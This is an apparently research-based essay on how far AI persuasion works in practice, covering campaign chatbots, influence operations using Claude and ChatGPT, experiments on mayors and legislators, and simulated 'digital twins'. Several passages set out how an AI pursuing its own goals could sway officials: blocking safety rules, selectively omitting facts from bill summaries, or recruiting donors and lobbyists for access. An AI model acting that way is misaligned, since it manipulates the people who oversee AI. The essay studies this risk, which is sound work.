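| Vector Political, a vendor | 5–10% | 10–20%, for ten or more texts |

Vector Political claims a 5–10% reply rate, but as the vendor it has an interest in reporting a high number. It also said that it had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. Both claims can be true if each voter received several texts, but then a campaign has to pay for several texts per voter to get that reply rate.

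In December 2025, the disinformation researcher Ethan Porter predicted in The Spokesman-Review that it would be very hard to get people to engage with such chatbots outside experiments. The reply rates support his prediction, and they may fall. Voters already ignore many campaign texts, and Apple has introduced filters that move some of them out of the main inbox, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*.

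Convos, the vendor in that article, says that some people reply more readily when they know they are texting with an AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK read descriptions of campaign outreach by a human or a chatbot. In both countries, people judged the chatbot worse on five of six measures, including how acceptable it was and how much they would trust the organisation behind it. The exception was willingness to take part, the measure most relevant to reply rates. Using chatbots may therefore harm a campaign's goodwill more than its reply rate, though participants were only imagining the conversation.

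### What a million texts might achieve

Suppose a campaign texts one million voters, 1.7% reply, and 15% of those stay engaged. If each of these longer conversations raises support for the candidate by an average of 10 percentage points, the campaign gains:

1,000,000 × 0.017 × 0.15 × 0.10 = 255 votes

That is about one vote for every 3,900 people texted. If all 255 voters switched from the opponent, the margin would move by 510 votes, slightly less than the 537 that decided Florida in 2000. The 10-point effect is an assumption, because nobody has published a randomised test of these chatbots on real voters. The next table changes one factor at a time.

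| Change to the example | Votes gained |
|---|---|
| None | 255 |
| 0.9% reply, as in Wisconsin | 135 |
| 10% reply, the vendor's highest figure | 1,500 |
| 10% of repliers stay engaged | 170 |
| 20% of repliers stay engaged | 340 |
| Every reply leads to a full conversation | 1,700 |
| Effect of 2 points, as in the 2024 US presidential experiment | 51 |
| Effect of 20 points, as with newer chatbots on college fees | 510 |
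| Two-fifths of the effect lasts until the vote | 102 |

Because the factors multiply, doubling any of them doubles the result, but some have more room to grow than others. The reply rate could in principle rise almost sixtyfold before it reached 100%, the effect of a conversation tenfold, and the share who stay engaged less than sevenfold. The reply rates and effects that campaigns and experiments have reported each vary roughly tenfold, so within that range the two factors matter about equally.

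The engagement figure counts only people who stayed for an hour, which probably misses some persuasion, since conversations in the 2025 *Science* experiments averaged nine minutes and still changed opinions. But some replies are presumably insults or requests to stop, so an estimate of 1,700 votes would be far too optimistic.

Reach and effect are also connected, as in the tram example. If a better opening message got 10% to reply, the additional people replying would probably be less interested in politics, so they might stop replying sooner but be easier to persuade.

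### The cost of a persuaded voter

Low reach might not matter if reaching people were cheap enough. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that persuading a voter with a chatbot costs $48 to $74 (the published version has $75), compared with $100 for conventional campaigning. They tried three ways of finding people to talk with a chatbot and compared them with unskippable YouTube ads.

| Method | Cost per conversation or viewing | Assumed lasting effect, in points | Cost per vote |
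|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, unpaid volunteers | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Paid participants from Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |

The result depends largely on the effects in the third column. In the survey experiment, the chatbot and the human video both had a lasting effect of about 5 points. Chen and colleagues assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect in real life and that an advertisement would keep 1%, the lowest guess among the 12 specialists they consulted. With their other figures, the cost per vote from advertising is $1 divided by the share of the effect that survives. At the specialists' median guess of 14%, it falls from $100 to about $7. Advertising costs less per vote than all three chatbot methods if slightly more than 2% of its effect survives.

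It is reasonable to treat the two differently, since someone typing to a chatbot is paying attention and someone waiting for a YouTube video may not be. But assuming no loss for the chatbot is generous, because Chen and colleagues found from the transcripts that people from Prolific engaged more readily than people from Meta. If the effect on Meta users were half as large, the cost per vote there would double, to between $106 and $148. Newer models should lower the cost. A later comparison by Chen, Kalla and Le found chatbots about one and a half times as persuasive as a campaign video on college fees.

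Recruiting people through Prolific is the cheapest method but also the hardest to expand. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the US, and talking to all of them would yield 5,500 votes. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and yield 21,000 votes, even on the pessimistic assumption.

In the example of a million texts, a campaign could pay at most about 2.5 cents per text, including the chatbot's running costs, to get votes at $100 each. If only two-fifths of the effect lasted, the limit would be about 1 cent.

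### Influence operations

Foreign governments and hired propagandists can use tactics that would be risky for an American campaign, such as inventing hundreds of people who all seem to agree. AI companies are well placed to catch some of these operators, because they use the companies' models to write posts.

Investigators often grade these operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020, before joining OpenAI. A category 1 operation stays within one community on one platform. A category 2 operation either spreads to other communities on that platform or appears on several platforms without spreading. Category 3 operations spread on several platforms, category 4 operations reach the mainstream media, and celebrities or other prominent people amplify category 5 operations. An operation reaches category 6 if it provokes a policy response or creates a risk of violence.

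OpenAI's first report on the subject, in 2024, covered five operations, and none scored above 2. Many operations had so little engagement that they used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts, according to Tadepalli, who calls them "*hilariously* ineffective". But 2024 models were much less capable than today's, so these operations are weak evidence of what a well-run one could achieve now.

A low score also doesn't necessarily mean that an operation failed to persuade. The scale measures how far a message spreads, and a newspaper article exposing an operation could raise its score even if nobody believed the message. In *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms* (2025), Anthropic described a commercial service that had used Claude to run more than 100 fake personas and to decide when each should like, share or comment on a post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands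 of real accounts, but none of their content went viral. The operators seem to have preferred slow, long-term engagement, which might never score highly even if it worked.

Tadepalli also mentions that a watchdog called the Midas Project found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell chips to China. He doubts that a post from an unknown account ever changed anyone's mind. He may be right, but anyone persuaded by such a post would probably not know that the account was fake.

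### Is real-world AI persuasion missing?

Tadepalli argues that every campaign and intelligence agency now has access to models that out-persuade experts, so if the experiments were a good guide to real life, the effects should be visible. He looks at advertisements, texting, polls and influence operations and finds almost none. He thinks this is because participants in experiments volunteer their attention, often don't hold their views strongly, and treat the AI as a trusted source. He also thinks the finding matters beyond persuasion, because most evidence of AI progress comes from tasks with checkable answers, and persuasion is a rare example of a fuzzier task on which test results can be compared with the real world.

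His most specific evidence comes from the polls. If AI messages had won people over late in the campaign, Republicans, who paid for most of the AI advertising, should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is weak evidence. A poll taken after people have changed their minds already includes the change, and nearly three-quarters of the known AI spending had happened by mid-October. Polls also miss for reasons unrelated to persuasion, such as wrong guesses about who will vote. And an effect on votes could easily be too small to notice. If the AI advertisements worked as well as television advertising in Spenkuch and Toniatti's study, at $170 per vote, $187 million would have gained about 1.1 million votes, or roughly one point in an electorate of more than 100 million. A polling error of four points in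 the other direction would have hidden that effect.

It would be just as unjustified to draw the opposite conclusion and credit Democratic chatbots with the unexpected Democratic votes. The same reasoning could support that conclusion, since the chatbots in West Virginia and Wisconsin worked for a Democrat and a liberal judge. The Wisconsin result doesn't support it either, because Chris Taylor, the judge whom the chatbot supported, won by a wide margin. Under the assumptions used above, 10,000 replies would have gained her about 150 votes.

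Republicans spent more on AI and lost, but nobody knows how they would have done if they had spent the same money on ordinary advertisements. A party that expects to lose may also be more willing to try something new, which would make AI look less effective than it is.

Simon's narrower argument holds up better. Simon accepts that chatbots are persuasive in experiments, but calls this the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing an existing view is harder still. Campaigns can test the claim about attention by counting replies, without having to interpret an election. Even if everyone who replied in Wisconsin had changed sides, the chatbot would have won over less than 1% of the people it texted. Better arguments could not have raised that limit unless more people read them.

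Getting people's attention is harder for a campaign that texts strangers than for a chatbot people already use, although that kind of chatbot also achieved little in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues. Covert influence is a further problem for Tadepalli's argument. If a voter changes sides after months of friendly exchanges with a fake account, a poll records the new opinion but not its cause. The lack of visible effects is still evidence against the idea that AI was already swinging large numbers of votes, because campaigns had every reason to use a method that powerful and their vendors had every reason to advertise it.

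A randomised experiment could settle much of this for text messages. If a campaign left random voters off its list and compared them with the rest, it would need about 60 million people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect in the example. It would need far fewer people if it waited until voters replied, then gave a random half of them a chatbot that only discussed, say, polling hours. Texting about two million people would produce enough replies, provided that nearly everyone who replied also answered a survey afterwards.

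## Persuading officials: Brazilian mayors and US state legislators

Officials are harder to study than voters because there are fewer of them and they have little time for researchers. A few teams have still run randomised experiments on dozens or hundreds of officials at once, usually with help from an organisation the officials already knew. Almost none of these experiments involved AI, but they show how often a briefing or a request changes what an official does.

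### Evidence for Brazilian mayors

Brazil has 5,570 municipalities, and their elected mayors have a lot of personal control over local policy. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran two experiments at conferences of the National Confederation of Municipalities, a non-partisan body that most municipalities belong to.

The first experiment involved 764 officials, about half of them mayors. Working privately on a tablet, each official estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. They could then bid lottery tickets for a trip to the United States to see the results of a real study. The average bid was worth about $36. Between 80% and 90% of the officials got the results whatever they bid, so the researchers could also observe those who weren't especially keen to know. The officials then gave a second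 estimate.

On average, the officials moved their estimates about a third of the way towards the study's result. They responded about as much to disappointing results as to encouraging ones, and they didn't discount evidence that contradicted them. But about a quarter didn't change their estimates at all, so a persuader who needs one particular official may be unable to change that official's mind.

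The officials gave more weight to larger studies, but the difference was smaller than statistics would justify. Under simple assumptions, a study of 1,420 people deserved about 11 times the weight of a study of 130, but the officials gave it only 1.8 times as much. The experiment doesn't show whether they trusted the small study too much or the large one too little. If they trusted the small one too much, a persuader could do fairly well with weak evidence.

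Changing a number on a tablet doesn't commit an official to anything, so the second experiment tested whether officials adopted a policy. It covered 1,818 mayors who attended a national convention in 2016. The researchers invited a random 881 of them to a 45-minute session about sending reminder letters to taxpayers, which had increased tax payments in trials elsewhere. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminders.

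Attendance among the invited mayors was 37.9%. Attending raised the probability that a municipality used reminders by 10.3 percentage points, from 31.7% in the control group. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from just below zero to about 21 points. The estimate was similar whether the researchers used the mayors' answers or their tax officials' answers, which makes it less likely that mayors were just saying what the interviewers wanted to hear.

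### What one invitation achieved

Fewer than 1% of the control group got into a session, so an invitation raised attendance by about 37 percentage points. The average effect of an invitation on policy was therefore:

0.37 × 10.3 ≈ 3.8 percentage points

That is one additional municipality for every 26 invitations, or about 34 from all 881. In the tram example, which used invented numbers, the AI had a 2% chance of persuading the mayor. The Brazilian figure isn't much higher, even though a trusted organisation hosted the sessions, the mayors had already travelled to the convention, and the proposal was cheap and likely to bring in money.

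So low reach limits targeted persuasion too, though 38% is far better than the roughly 1% of voters who reply to a chatbot's texts. A campaign can make up for a low response rate by contacting more people. A persuader can do the same if any of several mayors would be enough, but not if they need a specific one. If each invitation had an independent 3.8% chance of success, inviting 18 mayors would give an even chance of winning over at least one.

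The persuader also can't choose who turns up. College-educated mayors were 15 percentage points more likely to attend than others, and younger mayors were 7 points more likely. Some mayors never received the invitation because their contact details were out of date.

### Lobbyists and a legislative staffer

The Brazilian mayors trusted the host of their sessions, which had no obvious interest to promote, whereas legislators know that lobbyists do. For *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023), Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer persuaded three lobbyists in two US states to choose at random which legislators they briefed, or which bills they briefed them on. The lobbyists were working on real bills and already had good relationships in the legislature.

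The first experiment took place in a southern state and concerned 16 bills to help military veterans. A citizen advocate, himself a disabled veteran, lobbied legislators in their offices. A staff member of the legislature's Veterans' Caucus, a group of members interested in the subject, gave the same information to other randomly chosen legislators. The researchers then counted how often legislators cosponsored the bills, or publicly added their names as supporters. In the other three experiments, all in a northern state, lobbyists for colleges sent legislators research summaries and asked them to tweet their support for education funding.

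| Experiment | Who gave the information, and how | Public support without it | Public support with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Citizen advocate, in person | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| 1 | Legislative staffer, in person | 16.3% | 26.7% |
| 2 | A college's lobbyist, by email | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| 3 | The same lobbyist, by email and post | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| 4 | President of a trade association, by email | 0% | 0% |

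None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect. The advocate met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him, so lack of access can't explain his result. The emails are a weaker test because some legislators may never have seen them, although several offices replied.

The staffer's raw advantage over the control group was 10.4 points, but much of it was luck, because two bills that were popular anyway came up unusually often in the staffer's briefings. After adjusting for this, Camp and colleagues estimate the effect at 4.0 points, with a standard error of 3.1 and an interval from about −2 to 10. The advocate's adjusted effect was −1.2 points, with a standard error of 2.1. The gap between the two messengers is therefore about 5 points, and by a rough calculation from those standard errors, it isn't statistically significant either.

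Camp and colleagues suggest that non-partisan staff are more credible than outside advocates. That is plausible, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. It compared one staffer with one advocate, so the difference could come from the two people rather than their jobs.

The northern experiments also left out some of the most important legislators. The second excluded certain party leaders because the college's lobbyist needed to contact them regardless of random assignment. The third repeated the second with mostly the same members, and the fourth excluded chamber leaders and the holders of key committee posts. The lobbyist presumably thought those party leaders were worth persuading, and a targeted persuader would care most about leaders like these.

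Lobbyists may also do their most effective work earlier, when legislators are still deciding what goes into a bill. In all four experiments, the bills or budget items already existed.

### A trusted briefing can also reduce support

An experiment in the same southern legislature a year earlier provides better evidence that staff can persuade legislators. For *Legislating while Learning* (2018), Zelizer worked as an intern for the Veterans' Caucus and offered one-to-one briefings to 76 legislators, all of whom accepted. Each heard about four bills, chosen at random from 16.

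Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they had heard about in a briefing and 8.1% of those they hadn't, a difference of 5.4 points (interval 1.1 to 9.6). Camp and colleagues say their own experiment used the same staffer, so one person, who was also one of the researchers, seems to have given the briefings in both experiments. It is hard to know how well another staffer would have done.

The briefings mainly affected legislators already inclined to support a bill, judging by how often they had cosponsored its sponsor's other bills. The briefings hardly affected legislators who rarely agreed with the sponsor. Similarly, most of the additional signatures in the AI petition experiments came from people who already supported the cause.

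One of the 16 bills contained a drafting error, which some legislators heard criticized in their briefings. The sponsor corrected the error before the vote, but only 16 of the 21 legislators who had heard the criticism voted for the bill, compared with 51 of the other 55. Zelizer singled out this bill after the fact, and the numbers are small, but the result suggests that a trusted adviser can reduce support for a proposal, and that doubts may remain after the problem is fixed.

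The briefings also affected legislators who hadn't received them. Using data from this experiment and a second one, Zelizer estimated that sharing an office with a briefed legislator had nearly 80% of the effect of being briefed. In Brazil, the mayors' tax officials also ended up with more accurate beliefs about reminder letters. A persuader who can't reach a decision-maker directly might therefore get some of the effect by persuading a colleague.

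### Restaurants and donors

The setting can matter as well as the messenger. In *Social Lobbying*, Grose, Lopez and colleagues (2022) worked with a lobbying firm that asked some randomly chosen California legislators to meet in their offices and others to meet at a restaurant, and did not lobby a third group. In both kinds of meeting, the lobbyist asked the legislator or a member of their staff to publicly support a policy on social media.

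The meetings worked in restaurants but not in offices. *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, the researchers' summary in Good Authority, puts the advantage of the restaurant meetings at more than 25 percentage points over both other groups. Camp and colleagues give 12 points for the same experiment. The larger figure may cover only legislators who actually had the meeting, and the smaller one every legislator the firm tried to meet, but neither account says so. As with Zelizer's briefings, the meetings had the least effect on legislators who were ideologically far from the lobbyist's client.

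An AI can't take anyone to dinner, so to use this method it would need a person to get the appointment and go on its behalf. Some people can get these appointments more easily than others.

Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested whether donors can get meetings with congressional officials more easily. A liberal organisation asked 191 congressional offices for a meeting about a bill to ban a chemical. Everyone who wanted to attend had donated to political campaigns, but the organisation mentioned this to only a random third of the offices and told the rest that the group were constituents.

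Of the 64 offices that knew they would be meeting donors, 8 (12.5%) offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff. Only 3 of the other 127 (2.4%) did. Similar proportions of offices granted any meeting (48% and 43%), so donor status mainly affected the seniority of the person the visitors met. These are small numbers, but a difference this large would rarely arise by chance.

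The experiment measured access and doesn't show whether the meetings changed anyone's mind. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, and the proportion was the same in both groups. But the experiment does show that money can improve a persuader's chances of getting a meeting, and an AI with money could presumably find donors or lobbyists willing to ask for one.

### Letters written by AI

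In the main experiment that did involve AI, in 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators. They describe the experiment in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the others. The emails argued for left-wing or right-wing positions on six issues, including gun control and taxes.

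Legislators replied to the AI's emails only about 2 percentage points less often than to the students'. On three of the issues there was no real difference. Some of the AI's emails contained mistakes that revealed an AI had written them, as when "Rebecca Johnson" introduced herself as a single father. Current models would make far fewer such mistakes.

A reply doesn't mean that the legislator agreed, or even read the email. Some of the replies to Camp and colleagues' lobbyists were form letters that thanked them for their views and took no position. Still, pretending to be a constituent might work better than lobbying openly. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which phone calls from an interest group's employee had no effect on state legislators, but some evidence suggested that calls from constituents had an effect.

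This method would probably become less effective the more people used it. In 2017, an American regulator asked for public comments on its internet rules and received 21.7 million, of which only 6% were unique. One student had used a script to submit seven million. Officials spotted the manipulation because so many comments were identical. AI-written comments would be harder to spot, but Kreps and Kriner expect that officials would then trust letters less and rely more on polls and public meetings.

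### How officials differ from voters

Voters mostly hear political arguments from strangers and the media, while officials have professional advisers. Those advisers provide information, but they also compete with any outsider who wants to change the official's mind.

The successful experiments took place where there was little competition. Nobody seems to have been campaigning against reminder letters in Brazil. The state Zelizer studied had 579 registered lobbyists, none of whom represented veterans. By contrast, Camp and colleagues' fourth experiment added one email from a trade association's president while dozens of its member colleges were already lobbying legislators on the same issue. Kalla and Broockman found a similar pattern among voters: campaigns could persuade them in primaries and ballot measures, but hardly at all in general elections.

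This would hurt an AI that wants something important, because a proposal to give it control of a weapons system, for example, would attract plenty of advisers, many of them hostile. Its chances would be better on decisions that get little attention. *Informational lobbying theory and effectiveness*, a research review on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a 65% probability that lobbying works better on issues the public isn't paying attention to, and 70% that lobbying against a proposal achieves more per dollar than lobbying for one, though it describes the evidence in this field as poor. If these estimates are right, an AI would find it easier to block a safety rule than to obtain new powers.

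The cost of a decision matters too. Hjort and colleagues chose reminder letters partly because they are cheap, simple and uncontroversial, and they caution that mayors might not respond in the same way to evidence for an expensive policy. In Zelizer's legislature, a bill to help student officers keep their scholarships would have cost more than $200,000 a year, and Zelizer thinks it probably failed for that reason, not because anyone opposed the idea. A tram line would cost far more than either, so the 10-point effect of a briefing on reminder letters is probably too high an estimate for the tram mayor.

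Officials also make their commitments in public. A legislator who cosponsors a bill leaves a record that opponents can use, which should make officials more cautious than participants in a survey experiment, who can move from 30 to 44 on a scale in private.

Persuading officials may also have longer-lasting results. Only about a seventh of the AI's effect on ordinary volunteers' opinions remained five to ten months after their conversations. The Brazilian interviewers found the additional reminder letters 15 to 24 months after the session. A municipality can keep sending letters even if the mayor no longer remembers the reasons for them.

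### Is a chatbot more like a lobbyist or a staffer?

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have had an AI model try to persuade officials. Researchers usually recruit ordinary people online, as Chen, Kalla and Le did for all 12,988 participants in the first of their two experiments comparing frontier models. The AI's lead over human experts in persuasion was also measured on ordinary volunteers.

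Researchers could fill this gap with Zelizer's design by giving legislators identical briefings and randomising whether the stated author is a chatbot, a staffer or a lobbyist. With 76 legislators and 16 bills, Zelizer had 1,216 combinations of legislator and bill to compare, so such a study wouldn't need thousands of officials.

Public evidence of how leaders use chatbots is also thin. Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, acknowledged in a newspaper interview that he used them, according to Il Blog di Beppe Grillo's *Quando il politico consulta ChatGPT, il caso del primo ministro svedese* (2025). Lloyd's *No 10 says PM writes ‘most of his own speeches’* (2026) reports that a photograph from November 2026 showed an aide to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking ChatGPT how to make a speech "a little more emotive". The government said it didn't use the suggestions, according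 to EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (2026). Polishing a speech is very different from advising on policy, but both cases suggest that chatbots already have the kind of access that lobbyists struggle to get.

A chatbot that an official chooses to consult resembles the staffer in most ways. The official starts the conversation, asks about whatever is on the agenda and has no particular reason to think the chatbot represents a client. Zelizer told legislators that the caucus hadn't endorsed any of the bills, and a chatbot can sound just as neutral.

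But the official can't easily check whether the chatbot is neutral. The company that writes its instructions has its own political interests, including in how governments regulate AI. If those instructions favoured one side, the chatbot would be lobbying the official with the same access as a staff member.

How much influence this would bring depends on how openly the chatbot argued. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models changed people's attitudes considerably when researchers told them to argue for a side. When the models simply discussed the topic, they had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had considered worth finding. The participants weren't officials, but the result suggests that a chatbot with mild political leanings would have little effect on an official who used it normally.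 A chatbot that argued hard might persuade more, but it would also start to sound like a lobbyist.

An AI could influence legislators without arguing, by leaving things out. If Zelizer's briefings had not mentioned the drafting error, the 21 legislators would probably have supported the bill about as often as everyone else, without hearing anything false. A chatbot that summarises bills selects what to leave out of every summary. Most of the specialists who deferred to an AI coding agent didn't seem to notice, and a busy legislator may not either.

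Officials would also give a chatbot many more chances to persuade them than voters did in the eight-week experiment on covert persuasion. A legislator on a tax committee, for example, might ask it about taxes every day.

A chatbot could also advise far more officials than a person could. Zelizer took about a month to brief 76 legislators, while one popular chatbot could advise all of the roughly 7,200 whom Kreps and Kriner emailed. If similar bills came before every state and the chatbot had the same 5.4-point effect, nearly 400 more legislators would add their names to the bills. That estimate is optimistic for the persuader, because the 5.4-point effect came from an issue with no lobbyists and from a staffer the legislators had met.

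The officials with the fewest human advisers are probably the easiest to influence in this way. The legislators in Zelizer's study worked part-time and had little staff. A president or defence minister can have many people check a summary before acting on it, although some of those people may be using the same chatbot.

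## Predicting and tailoring to one particular person

An official may consult a chatbot every day, but that access is of limited use to an AI that can't predict what would change the official's mind. Experiments on officials measure average effects, which don't show what would persuade a particular official.

### Averages and individuals in numbers

Suppose a message raises support for the tram by 10 points on average, and individual responses have a standard deviation of 20 points. These ranges cover 95% of outcomes:

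Average of 10,000 people: 10 ± 1.96 × 20 ÷ √10,000 ≈ 9.6 to 10.4

One person: 10 ± 1.96 × 20 ≈ −29 to +49

A campaign can be nearly certain of raising average support for the tram by about 10 points among 10,000 people, even though 31% of them would become less supportive. For a single mayor, the odds depend on how far the mayor has to move. The chance of success is 69% if any movement in favour is enough, 50% if it takes at least 10 points, and 16% if it takes at least 30. So an AI doesn't need to predict much about a mayor who is almost convinced.

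The calculation assumes that individual responses follow a bell curve and that the AI knows its average and spread. A bell curve doesn't account for the scale's upper limit, since someone who starts at 80 out of 100 can't rise by 49. The calculation also treats the 10,000 people and the mayor as random draws from the population used to test the message, though a mayor isn't one.

It also assumes that people respond independently. Even a correlation of 0.01 between any two people's responses would widen the range for the average from ±0.4 points to about ±3.9, and adding more people would barely narrow it. Conversation between voters could change the average itself, if people who are persuaded go on to persuade their neighbours or if opponents organise. A test on isolated survey participants would miss both effects.

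The standard deviation of 20 points is invented. Researchers can't measure the true figure directly, but some evidence suggests that people respond to a given message in much the same way. If the true figure were 5 points, the range for the mayor would be only 0 to 20. The AI would then need to know almost nothing about the mayor, but it would also gain little from tailoring its message.

### Forecasting the results of experiments

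A campaign can measure a message's average effect by testing it, but language models can also forecast average effects without a test. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how representative samples of Americans would respond in 70 preregistered survey experiments, then compared the simulated answers between conditions. Across 476 effects, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results (1 would be a perfect linear relationship) and did at least as well as human forecasters.

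The version later published in *Nature* found that the correlations stayed high for studies that weren't public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization alone doesn't explain them. In a second collection of 15 very large studies, the correlations were lower but comparable to those for experts' pooled predictions.

GPT-4 was much better at ranking messages than at judging the size of their effects. In a commentary on the *Nature* study, the economist Steve Bickley says it estimated effects about twice as large as the real ones. For the tram message, that would mean forecasting a gain of 20 points instead of 10. A persuader who knew about the bias could halve the forecast, and one who only wanted to pick the best of 50 messages could ignore it. Bickley also warns that a model that refuses to write anti-vaccination posts might still help someone choose the most harmful ones from an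 existing set.

Forecasts may also work outside surveys. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy in predicting the outcomes of 276 field experiments from the economics literature. Accuracy varied widely and was lower for experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which are common subjects of political persuasion. Training on data from past experiments can improve forecasts. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a fairly small model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. Its predictions for unseen studies then matched the real spread of answers 26% better than they had before the training.

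Models are less reliable at predicting what the public already thinks. In the Pew Research Center report *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) writes that simulated respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. Simulating more people wouldn't fix this, because they would all come from the same model and share its errors. But a model can be wrong about how many people support a tram and still be right about which message would raise support more.

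### Simulating real people

The most encouraging study on predicting individuals is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed each of 1,052 Americans for two hours about their lives and views. The participants then answered surveys, played economic games for money and took part in five experiments. To simulate a person, the researchers put their whole interview transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person would.

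On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, the simulations matched the real person's answer 69% of the time. Random guessing would have matched 27% of the time. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 81% of the time, which is a sensible ceiling for any prediction. The often-quoted figure of 85% is the simulations' accuracy divided by this ceiling.

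Much of that accuracy didn't require an interview. Simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 71% of the ceiling. In the economic games, where participants had money at stake, the interviews did not significantly reduce error compared with simpler descriptions.

Predicting an answer to a familiar kind of question is also easier than predicting a response to something new. The simulations weren't given the survey answers, but the interview covered some of the same topics. For instance, it included a question about how people had responded to the increased attention to racism and policing, and the survey included questions on race relations. A persuader would need to predict how someone will react to an argument or a crisis that nobody has asked them about.

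A group led from Columbia University tested something closer to this, using a different set of simulated people. More than 2,000 Americans had answered over 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences, which took almost two and a half hours. Language models given those answers served as their "digital twins". *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that in earlier tests, the twins predicted people's answers to withheld questions with 71.7% accuracy, or about 88% of the ceiling. They reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects the researchers looked for.

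Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes such as whether they would share a particular article. They compared each person's answers with those of the twin:

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
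| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Accuracy here means closeness on the answer scale, so a guess of 6 when the person said 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83. Models given hundreds of personal answers were not significantly more accurate than models given only 14 demographic facts. The personal answers did improve the correlation, which measures how well a model's guesses rank people from low to high. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar backgrounds who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. A model given only their demographics might guess 3 for both, while the full twins might guess 3 and 5. All four guesses are off by one point, but the full twins put the two people in the right order.

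The correlation is far below those in Park and colleagues' study partly because the two teams calculated it differently. Park and colleagues compared answers across questions for each person. A model can do well on that measure by giving high ratings to the things nearly everyone rates highly. Peng and colleagues compared answers across people for each question, which is more relevant to an AI trying to predict how one mayor differs from the rest.

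Newer models didn't solve the problem. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but neither did as well as GPT-4.1 with adjusted settings, which reached a correlation of 0.23. The digital twins' answers were closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own. In November 2026, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* reached a similar conclusion about predicting personality from people's writing: "low average error is not, by itself, evidence of individualized behavior." GPT-4 was a partial exception on some traits.

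Life events are hard to predict too. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 research teams used data from a long-running study of American families to predict six outcomes, including eviction and layoffs, for families whose results the organisers had held back. Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020 that even the best entries explained only about a fifth of the variation in two outcomes and about a twentieth in the other four. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues later interviewed 40 families to find out why such predictions are often inaccurate, in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). A persuader may have an easier task, since a mayor reacts to an argument within minutes and that reaction depends less on luck than an eviction years later does. But what the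 mayor eventually does about the tram also depends on events and on other people.

### What a weak prediction is worth

If a model's predictions have a correlation of *r* with people's real responses, the remaining standard deviation is the original one multiplied by √(1 − *r*²). For a mayor whom the model expects to respond like the average person, the 95% ranges are:

| Correlation | Range for the mayor's response |
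|---|---|
| 0 (no personal information) | −29 to +49 |
| 0.20 (the digital twins) | −28 to +48 |
| 0.50 | −24 to +44 |
| 0.90 | −7 to +27 |

A twin as good as those in Peng and colleagues' study would therefore narrow the range by only 2%. Halving the range would take a correlation of about 0.87. The 2% may itself be too high, because the twins predicted people's answers, and predicting how a message would *change* an answer could be harder.

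The same weak prediction is much more useful to someone who can choose among many people. With a correlation of 0.20, an AI that ranked 10,000 voters by their predicted response and contacted only the top 100 would move them by about 21 points on average, compared with 10 for voters chosen at random. It would be wrong about many of the 100, but that wouldn't matter much. An AI that needs one particular mayor's signature can't benefit from choosing among people.

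Peng and colleagues' other findings are mixed for anyone trying to simulate a politician. The twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, which describes most leaders, but less accurate for people with strong political views and on political questions. They were also better informed and more rational than the people they imitated, so an AI that practiced on one might prepare a careful argument for a mayor who decides on other grounds.

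### Whether tailoring helps

A persuader could skip the simulation and give the model a few facts about the listener. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 600 short online debates with 900 people. Each participant argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either GPT-4 or another person. In half the debates, the opponent was given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

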